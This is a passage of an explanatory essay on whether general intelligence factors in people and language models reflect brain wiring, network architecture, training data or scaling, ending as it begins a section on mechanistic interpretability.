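Several quite different processes could produce people's scores on intelligence tests, as with their choices between products. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Psychologists have since found the pattern in nearly every large set of mental tests. Many neuroscientists now look for the cause of this pattern in the brain's wiring.

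### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and finds these correlations. The numbers are invented but typical in size.

| | Vocabulary | Shape puzzles | Arithmetic | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

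To extract a general factor, she finds a number for each test, called its loading, so that multiplying any two tests' loadings gives their correlation. The square of the vocabulary loading must then be 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for shape puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for digit memory. Real correlations don't fit this neatly, so a computer finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing them.

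A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. This share is 64% for vocabulary, 25% for digit memory and about 44% on average across the four tests. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, put the usual average at about 40%.

The factor is a useful summary. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (Metzen, Stammen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people's intelligence scores at ages 11 and 77 correlated at 0.63, and evidence that different sets of tests yield nearly the same *g* if each set is broad enough. But the psychologist calculated her loadings from the table alone, and the table doesn't show why the scores correlate.

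### Three causes that fit the same table

Spearman explained the general factor by a common cause. He thought that people differ in something like mental energy, which every test draws on. On this account, a test's loading on the factor measures how sensitive the test is to that common cause.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that a general factor can appear without any common cause if abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary may follow her arithmetic lessons more easily, for instance, and the lessons may teach her new words. In their model, called mutualism, an ability x₁ that gets help from another ability x₂ grows at the rate

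dx₁/dt = a x₁ (K₁ − x₁ + m x₂) / K₁

where K₁ is the level that x₁ would reach without help, m is the strength of the help and a sets the speed. If x₂ grows in the same way, both stop growing when x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁. Suppose K₁ and K₂ vary equally from child to child but have nothing to do with each other. The finished abilities will still have a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.55 when m is 0.3. With four abilities and suitable values for the help between them, the model can reproduce the whole table exactly.

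Overlap between the tests could also produce these correlations, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. A simple version of his idea reproduces the table. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, and vocabulary uses 64 of them, shape puzzles 49, arithmetic 36 and digit memory 25, all picked at random. Vocabulary and shape puzzles will share 31.36 processes on average. If a score is the sum of how well a person's processes work, the two tests will correlate at 31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56. The other five correlations will match the table as well, even though only about three of the 100 processes are common to all four tests.

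Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed a more realistic version, process overlap theory, in 2016. They argue that tests with very different content overlap mostly because they all need executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. These processes also act as bottlenecks, so someone who keeps losing track of what she has already tried will fail a shape puzzle however good her spatial skills are. On this view, *g* summarises the overlap and doesn't cause anything.

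Interventions could help decide between the three accounts. If a teaching programme enlarged children's vocabulary and changed nothing else, mutualism implies that their arithmetic would later improve too. The common-cause account implies that it wouldn't, because the programme wouldn't have changed the common cause. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who had taken vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about eighteen months apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, but the researchers hadn't manipulated anyone's vocabulary, so something else may have sped up improvement in both.

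In 2011 Kievit and colleagues described two ways in which brain measures might relate to *g*. Brain measures and test scores might all reflect one underlying property, in which case the brain measures should correlate with one another. Alternatively, many separate properties of the brain might jointly determine *g*, much as diet, sleep and exercise determine fitness. These properties wouldn't have to correlate, and two people could have the same *g* for different reasons. When Kievit and colleagues fitted both models to brain scans and test scores in 2012, the second did better. If the second model is right, no single brain property underlies *g*.

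### Network neuroscience theory

The psychologist Aron Barbey proposed in 2018 that *g* comes from the organisation of the whole brain rather than from any one region or network, an idea he called network neuroscience theory. In an early test of this theory against four rivals, reported by the University of Illinois in *Study: Network neuroscience theory best predictor of intelligence*, Barbey, Evan Anderson and their team gave 297 students a range of mental tests and scanned their brains at rest. They tried to predict the test results from the brain connections that are important according to each theory. Every theory's connections had some predictive power, but those of the whole brain predicted the results best, even after the team adjusted for the number of regions involved.

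Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026), a team that again included Barbey, tested the theory in more detail in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*. They used data on 831 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans and test scores. Petrova (2026) describes the method in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*. The team mapped the brain's physical connections with diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, and recorded its activity at rest with functional MRI. They combined the two to estimate how much each connection could transmit, then used linear models to predict *g* from these estimates. They checked their findings in a separate sample of 145 people.

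| Prediction of the theory | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Many networks contribute to *g* | Connections across the whole brain predicted *g* better than those of any single network |
| Weak, long-range connections matter | The weak connections that predicted *g* spanned longer distances, and the strong ones tended to be short |
| Some regions can drive the brain into hard-to-reach states, an ability called modal control | People with higher *g* had more modal control in regions linked to executive function and vision |
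| The brain should be a "small world", with tight local clusters and short paths between them | People with higher *g* had more clustering and shorter paths |

According to The Debrief's *New Study Reveals Intelligence Doesn’t Come From One Part of the Brain*, a single factor accounted for nearly 59% of the variation in the test scores. This figure corresponds to the 44% in the invented example and doesn't measure how well the brain scans predicted intelligence. A 2018 study by Julien Dubois and colleagues is a better guide to what scans can predict. It used resting scans from the same project and accounted for about 20% of the variation in *g*. Predictions that accurate would correctly identify which of two people had the higher *g* about 65% of the time.

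The first result in the table supports the theory less than it may seem to, because connections all over the brain could each make a small local contribution to *g*. Similarly, a person's health depends on organs all over the body, but not necessarily on one property of the body as a whole. The result counts against theories that put intelligence in one network, but only the finding about small worlds concerns a property of the whole brain.

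The finding about modal control has a different problem. Researchers usually calculate it from a simple model in which a matrix A of connection strengths turns each state of the brain into the next. The modal control of region i is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ²) vᵢⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of A, which set how quickly each pattern of activity fades, and vᵢⱼ is region i's part in pattern j. This looks like a measure of how well a region can steer the brain. But if A is symmetric, as it usually is in this work, the formula simplifies to

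Cᵢ = 1 − Σₖ Aᵢₖ²

which is one minus the sum of the region's squared connection strengths. Any weakly connected region therefore gets a high score, wherever its connections lead.

Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, tested whether this matters in practice, using data from about 950 people in the Human Connectome Project. Modal control predicted *g* about as well as simple connection strength did, with no significant difference. Barbey's theory also links modal control to solving new problems, and a different measure, average control, to using what one already knows. Ng and colleagues found that the two measures predicted both abilities almost equally well. They did not test the theory's assumption that hard thinking takes the brain into states that need more energy to reach. So the evidence for "control" could just as well be evidence that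 the strength of some connections matters.

### Conflicting results on efficiency

If small-world organisation helps people to think, global efficiency should too. To calculate it, researchers find the shortest path between every pair of regions and average the inverses of their lengths. Three regions in a chain have path lengths of 1, 1 and 2, so their efficiency is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. Joining the two ends raises the efficiency to 1.

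In *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*, Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025) found no meaningful relationship between *g* and either global efficiency or small-world organisation. They studied 5,937 children and then repeated the analysis on 847 adults. In *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, Petrova (2026) reports that their paper in *Cerebral Cortex* covers nine whole-brain measures, and that even all nine together barely predicted *g*.

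The adults came from the Human Connectome Project, which has data on about 1,200 people, so at least 470 of them must also have been among the 831 in the other study. Differences between the two groups are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

A more likely reason is that the two teams defined a connection differently. Molloy and colleagues used only functional MRI, where two regions count as connected if their activity rises and falls together. That can happen without any fibre between them, for example if a third region drives both. Wilcox and colleagues included the fibres.

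Other studies show the same split. Metzen and colleagues found no link between *g* and global efficiency or small-world organisation in functional scans of more than 2,000 people, in any of four separate samples. Buchanan and colleagues mapped the fibres of 38,824 people and found that those with higher *g* had somewhat more efficient networks. Two studies of survivors of glioma, a type of brain tumour, each with a healthy comparison group, found correlations of opposite sign between clustering and estimated IQ. The correlation was 0.69 for fibres in *Brain network topology and its cognitive impact in adult glioma survivors* (2024) and −0.41 for activity in *Increased functional network segregation in glioma patients posttherapy* (2025).

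Part of the result for fibres may be due to brain size. Buchanan and colleagues found the strongest associations with *g* when they counted the fibre paths their software traced between regions, and these counts correlated at 0.80 with brain volume. When they corrected for the size of each region, the average association between a region's efficiency and *g* fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They suggest that people with larger brains may score higher partly because they have more wiring, so the correction could remove a real effect. Someone could test this by calculating efficiency from fibres, from activity and from both combined in the same 831 people, with and without a correction for brain size.

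Studies of single regions agree more that wiring and *g* are related, though not about where. Molloy and colleagues found that *g* was higher when the temporal poles and cerebellum were better connected within their own local networks, and lower when the striatum was. In 309 adults, Hilger, Ekman and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks*, had also found links between intelligence and measures of single regions, but none with the number or size of the brain's modules. But Metzen and colleagues found no regions that predicted *g* consistently in their four samples. Those samples were much smaller than Molloy's sample of children, so they could have missed weak effects.

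### Do these studies explain intelligence?

Imaging researchers often write that *g* "relies on" or "depends on" a feature of the brain's wiring. These are causal claims, but the researchers measured people without changing anyone's wiring. The wiring might cause the high scores, years of mental work might have shaped the wiring, or something else might affect both.

There is good evidence that social and economic circumstances explain much of the association between brain wiring and IQ. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek, Donohue and colleagues, 2025) related 649 facts about children to their brain scans, using the same American study that supplied Molloy's sample of children. Of the 40 facts most strongly related to functional connections, 37 concerned the child's social and economic circumstances. Adjusting for these circumstances shrank the associations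 between brain and IQ by 40%. Among children from better-off backgrounds, the team could not detect any association. The difficulty of studying a narrower group doesn't fully explain this, because the link between circumstances and the brain remained strong among children with higher IQs.

Marek and colleagues suspect that poor sleep and stress are partly responsible. The connections related to IQ were mostly in sensory and motor areas, and their pattern did not resemble the brain's activity during mental tasks. Such an adjustment can also remove real effects of the brain on test scores if those effects vary with family income. But the result still makes it risky to assume that a wiring pattern that predicts *g* is the mechanism that produces thought.

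Brain injuries are the closest thing to an intervention on human wiring. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues compared the injuries of 241 patients with their test scores. Damage to certain frontal and parietal areas, mainly on the left, and to the fibres between them lowered *g* most. In the same year, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that the more damage patients had in a particular set of frontal and parietal regions, the more problem-solving ability they lost, while damage elsewhere mattered much less. These studies give better causal evidence than scans of healthy people. They also count against a purely global theory, because an injury's effect depends on its location.

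Even so, an injury shows that a region is needed without showing what the region does. To solve a puzzle with a grid of shapes, one of them missing, someone might notice that the shape makes a quarter turn at each step along a row, remember this while checking the columns, and work out the missing shape. Network neuroscience theory doesn't mention any of these operations. A researcher who knew the efficiency of a person's brain and the modal control of every region could estimate how many puzzles the person would solve, but not how they would solve one or which wrong answer they would choose if they failed. In Kaplan and Craver's terms, the theory's variables correspond to real features of the brain, but not to the steps of any task.

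Scanning people while they work on problems brings researchers closer to those steps. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* (2025) reports a link between intelligence and how widely brain regions' connections spread across different networks, but no link with how strongly the regions were connected overall. That link fits Barbey's emphasis on long-range communication, but it doesn't show what the regions communicate. How well scans predict intelligence is also a poor guide to which tasks use the relevant processes. In *Choosing explanation over performance* (2024), scans made during a language task or a memory task predicted intelligence better than scans made during a task about relations between objects, even though intelligence tests include many questions about relations.

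Small-world wiring also can't give people their general abilities by itself. When Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced the idea in 1998, their examples included the power grid of the western United States and the nervous system of a worm with about 300 neurons, and neither has those abilities. A person whose brain is less of a small world than most can still learn to cook, argue and do sums. So at best, measures like this explain some of the differences between people. To show even that, someone would have to change the wiring and find that scores on many tests changed with it.

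### General factors among language models

Researchers have also extracted general factors from the test scores of language models. In 2023 David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and 88 from an older one, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor (correlation 0.49). In the same year Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the scores better than one. The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests are used.

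All three explanations of the human factor could also apply to AI models. Models are trained with very different amounts of text and computing power, which could raise or lower every score at once. The tests overlap because nearly all require a model to read a question and answer in the right format. Skills may also help one another during training, as in mutualism. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

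Engineers have one big advantage over psychologists, because they can intervene. They can train two copies of the same network on different amounts of text and compare their scores on every test. They can also train one copy further on arithmetic alone and see whether its reading improves. The same kind of experiment in children would test mutualism.

A common factor among models is useful for prediction. If a new model does well on ten tests, it will probably do well on an eleventh of the same kind. But, as with the gadgets and their batteries, the factor can't show that the models contain a general-purpose part. It also doesn't show that the abilities of models and people have the same cause. Kelly and colleagues found that models and people have trouble with different tasks, so a high score on the models' factor may reflect different strengths from a high *g* in a person.

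## Does a neural network's architecture explain its abilities, or does its training?

Engineers can modify neural networks, so they can test whether a network's abilities depend on its design or its training. Almost all of today's large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. People often cite this design to explain what the models can do, and sometimes to argue that there are things they will never do.

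### One layer, step by step

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. Each layer of a transformer updates all the vectors in two stages, called attention and feed-forward.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Suppose the text is "Maria lost her keys, so she" and the layer is updating the vector for "she". It multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights to get a query, q. It also multiplies the vector of every token so far by two other matrices, which gives each token j a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. It then gives each token the score

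sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

If "Maria" scored 2, "keys" scored 0 and the other tokens scored too low to matter, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. The layer mixes the values in these proportions, multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the vector for "she". That vector now contains some information about Maria. A real layer does this many times in parallel, using different matrices each time.

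The feed-forward stage works on each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero (or does something similar), multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the original vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

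GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers and uses vectors with 12,288 entries. The matrices in one layer contain about 12 × 12,288² weights, or 1.8 billion, so all 96 layers contain about 174 billion.

These weights start out random. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how engineers measure the model's predictions during pretraining, the main stage of training. For example, they give the model "I really like" and look up the probability p it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, the same measure Binz and colleagues used to score Centaur. Training repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

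In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can see and measure everything that goes into a trained network: its architecture, its data, its task and the rule for updating its weights. They conclude that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because any of these things are hidden.

The same description of a layer fits a model that can translate Spanish and one that can't, because both perform the same operations with different weights. It even fits a network with random weights, which outputs gibberish. A complete list of the weights determines everything the model does, but like a chip's wiring plan with no labels, it doesn't explain what the parts do.

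### What the design does explain

The most common design for language models before the transformer was the LSTM, which reads one token at a time and stores information about them in a memory of fixed size. A memory of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible states. If an LSTM reads strings longer than b bits, some of them must leave its memory in the same state, so it can't repeat them all correctly. A transformer keeps the vectors of every earlier token and can use them later. In 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues used an argument of this kind to show that transformers can copy much longer strings than designs with a fixed memory, and their experiments supported this result.

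This is a good explanation by Woodward's standard, because it shows what would happen if someone enlarged the memory, and it applies however the network was trained. The same design explains why transformers need so much computation for long texts. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

The design also limits reasoning. Suppose a transformer reads a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row, which start in the order ABCDE, and has to give the final order immediately. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives BCADE, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. Because the sequence of swaps matters, the network can't simply count how often each instruction occurs, as it could to tell whether a light was on after many presses of a switch.

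A person given a list of instructions for rearranging cups would follow them one by one. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this for a long list, because each token passes through the same number of layers however long the list is. It could instead combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That would take 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so for any fixed number of layers, some lists would still be too long. A cleverer method avoids this limit for four cups, but it doesn't work for five, for the same mathematical reason that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree.

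In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that a certain type of circuit can solve in a fixed number of steps. David Barrington had shown in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows the number of steps to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no such transformer can track the objects through lists of rearrangements of every length. Complexity theorists generally believe that it is larger, but nobody had proved this when Merrill and Sabharwal published their result.

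Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a transformer can overcome the limit by writing out intermediate steps. If it writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, it only has to look up the latest order and apply the next instruction. One written step per instruction is enough for the cups, but a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length helps very little. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, a slightly generalised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

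This theorem concerns only what happens as inputs grow without limit. Kelly and colleagues used short questions, so it does not by itself explain why Gemini 4 Carbon got so much worse at mathematical and rule-following tasks when they cut its thinking. A network with dozens of layers might have enough of them to answer a short question in one pass but not have learned to do so. The theorem is also about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them. A transformer that can write an unlimited number of steps can compute anything computable, as ACT-R can, but we cannot infer from this which tasks it will actually do.

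### Changing the design and changing the data

Centaur predicts people's choices much better than Llama does, although their designs are nearly the same. Transformers also have very different abilities depending on whether they were trained on text, images or protein sequences. The design can't explain these differences because it hardly varies.

Networks with different designs can also end up very similar. Simon and colleagues describe a long debate about whether transformers are better at vision than convolutional networks, an older design that applies the same small filter across an image. The two performed similarly when researchers matched their data, computing power and training methods. Simon and colleagues also note that diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing random noise, produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise even when their designs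 differed.

A network's architecture does affect how much computing it needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small networks with and without the main innovations of that period. At the smallest scale, a modern transformer reached a given loss with only about 8 times less computing than an LSTM. With a lower target loss, the advantage rose to 29 times.

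The advantage grew because the transformer improves faster than the LSTM as computing increases. Part of the loss is irreducible, since no model can predict text perfectly. The rest falls roughly as aC⁻ᵅ for an LSTM and bC⁻ᵝ for a transformer, where C is the amount of computing and β is larger than α. Setting these two terms equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). If α were 0.06 and β were 0.09, a thousand times more computing would make the advantage ten times larger.

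Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 2023 computing budgets and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, which is 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between network size and the amount of text. But their largest transformer had only 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so the factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. They also acknowledge that someone might find better ways to train LSTMs.

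Their results show that how much the architecture explains depends on what it is compared with. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", a transformer that runs only some of its weights for each token. As budgets grow, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

New network designs were found to help most at large scale, but this may not have been inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found such designs because they were scaling up their models. If budgets had stayed small, they might have found designs better suited to small networks.

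Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on different datasets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained seven generations of transformer, from 2019's GPT-2 to 2025's OLMo-2, on seven public text datasets from the same years. At their largest budget, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Moving from the oldest recipe and dataset to the newest gave a gain of about 15 times, far less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give, although Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent.

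These results conflict less than they appear to. Every model that Patel and Han trained was a transformer, so their experiment did not test the switch to transformers, the change that mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' results. Plausibly, that switch made a large difference and data has mattered more since. Patel and Han add that many refinements to the transformer were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments can't show. They also measured ability with ten fairly easy tests. Models trained on a collection full of scientific papers and computer code did worse on these tests than models trained on an older collection, but they might have done better on tests of science or programming.

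A model's abilities depend not only on how efficient its pretraining was but also on the training it gets afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. He compared the pretraining losses of several OpenAI models with an index of their abilities. Faisal reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

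| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published the models' architectures, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A change in architecture could also explain the gain, but that seems less likely, because it would have to greatly improve the model's abilities without improving its text prediction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that models trained to reason before answering were responsible.

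Faisal also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth in computing. "Algorithmic progress" usually means any improvement that extra computing doesn't account for, so it doesn't have to come from better architecture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it may be better data.

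### Does predicting the next word set a limit?

"Predicting the next word" describes a language model's output and the goal of its pretraining, but not how the model arrives at its predictions. For example, there are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers to multiply, several times the number of weights in GPT-3, so a network of that size couldn't store all the answers. If it reliably predicted the digits that follow "=" for new pairs, it would need some method of multiplying. Critics often argue that a language model can't reason or understand because it only predicts the next word, but that goal doesn't determine which method the model uses or rule any out.

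Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also reports mathematical results that are hard to reconcile with the critics' conclusion. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), one of OpenAI's models has begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

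Training also no longer consists only of predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and working programs, even ones that would be unlikely in human-written text. The model still produces one token at a time, but that doesn't mean it can't plan ahead, since people speak one word at a time and can still plan a sentence.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in their 2025 book *Going Whole Hog*, call arguments like the critics' the "Just an X" fallacy. They think we should start from what language models visibly do, such as answering questions, and infer mental states from that. If a model answers questions, they argue, it knows things, and if it knows things, it has beliefs. They are right that a low-level description doesn't by itself rule out a high-level ability, just as a description of neurons doesn't rule out thought. They may not be right about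 beliefs, and even if they are, their argument would show that models have certain abilities without explaining how.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, has made a more specific case against language models. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, he argued, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would stay on course less than 1% of the time.

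The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Suppose instead that a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10% chance of getting back on course. In the long run it would be on course 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, no matter how long the answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning often correct earlier steps, so the formula doesn't describe them well. How often they recover depends on their training and can't be determined from their architecture.

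In 2022, LeCun proposed a system with a separate "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions in an abstract form, so that it needn't predict every pixel of what it will see. He also thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world. He would expect the many visual errors in Kelly and colleagues' test, but poor visual training data could cause the same errors in any design. Researchers would have to train both kinds of system on the same images and video, with similar budgets, to show that the design is at fault.

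The argument about the cups is much stronger than these because it specifies a task, a design and a number of steps, and proves, given one assumption, that the design can't do the task. The same proof shows how to avoid the limit.

### Explaining a network by how engineers made it

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can train a network to recognise images, but the trained network has millions of weights, which may have no short description. They concluded that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that produces it than through its trained weights, and conjectured that the same is true of brains. Also in 2019, Blake Richards and many colleagues recommended that neuroscientists study a brain's objectives, learning rules and architecture instead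 of trying to describe what each neuron responds to.

This approach explains some things well, such as why a model can't translate Spanish if its training text contained none, and why networks with different weights have similar abilities. But Lillicrap and Kording's contrast is a little misleading, because the 100 lines can't produce a trained network without the data. A language model's training text contains trillions of tokens, so a complete training recipe, which includes that text, is no shorter than the model's list of weights.

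The recipe also can't explain differences between networks that share it. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies had the same design, pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored about 84%. The researchers also tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Someone would have to look inside the better copies to find out what they were doing differently.

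Simon and colleagues want to explain neural networks through a mathematical science of training, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict how training proceeds, what representations and weights result, and how well the network performs. They compare it to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure without following each molecule.

Theorists can already explain some of what happens during training. One example involves the learning rate, η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Near the bottom of a valley where the loss is ½λx², a step changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and moves x further from the bottom. In experiments that used all the data at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists have worked out how the overshooting itself pushes the weights back towards flatter regions,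 which explains why the curvature stops rising.

Another example is closer to explaining an ability. In a simplified network with two layers and no step that sets negative entries to zero, the strength u with which the network has learned a pattern grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where s is the pattern's strength in the data. From a small start, a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals is a stronger pattern than the difference between roses and oaks, so the network learns it earlier. The equation follows from the learning rule and the data, and it predicts the order in which abilities appear.

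Real language models are far more complicated than this, and Simon and colleagues say that no unified theory of such networks exists yet. They also expect a finished theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. It might predict how quickly a network learns a kind of sentence, or how large the network must be to learn it. They look to mechanistic interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning, to explain how the network determines who visited whom.

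### Do scaling laws explain abilities?

The best-known regularities in deep learning are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size, its data and the computing used in training. In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

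DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Hoffmann's team used a similar amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a lower loss, 1.94, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found mistakes in the estimated constants, but the formula still gives Chinchilla the lower loss when the constants are corrected.

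A scaling law correctly predicts how the loss changes when engineers change the size of a network or the amount of data, which helps to explain why Chinchilla beat Gopher. But it doesn't describe the steps by which a network predicts a word, just as the gas law doesn't describe how the molecules in a heated balloon push it outward. Nobody can fully explain the law itself either. Simon and colleagues report that researchers can't yet derive the exponents from the data and the design of realistic networks.

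The link from loss to ability is even weaker. overfeed.news gives OpenAI's own losses on a private collection of computer code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. A rise from 37% to 47% gives no reason to expect that a model will start to prove new theorems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

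One reason is that the loss is an average. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model now almost never gets a sum wrong, but its average loss has fallen by only (ln 99)/1,000, or about 0.005. Many other small improvements could lower the loss by the same amount without affecting arithmetic.

Charts of loss against time explain even less. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have given badly wrong predictions, and the chart doesn't show what changed. Raschka wants the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of more compute from those of better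 methods. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.70, but he can't identify them from the loss curve.

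## What have interpretability methods explained inside neural networks?

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain the behaviour of a trained network, such as one of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, in terms of the causal mechanisms inside it.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should look for the structure a network acquires in training, not the design its engineers specified beforehand. One of their examples is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the most influential part of the picture will point to the label, but that doesn't explain why CLIP relies on the label more than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text. This finding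 explains the mistake and lets us predict that other labels will cause it too.

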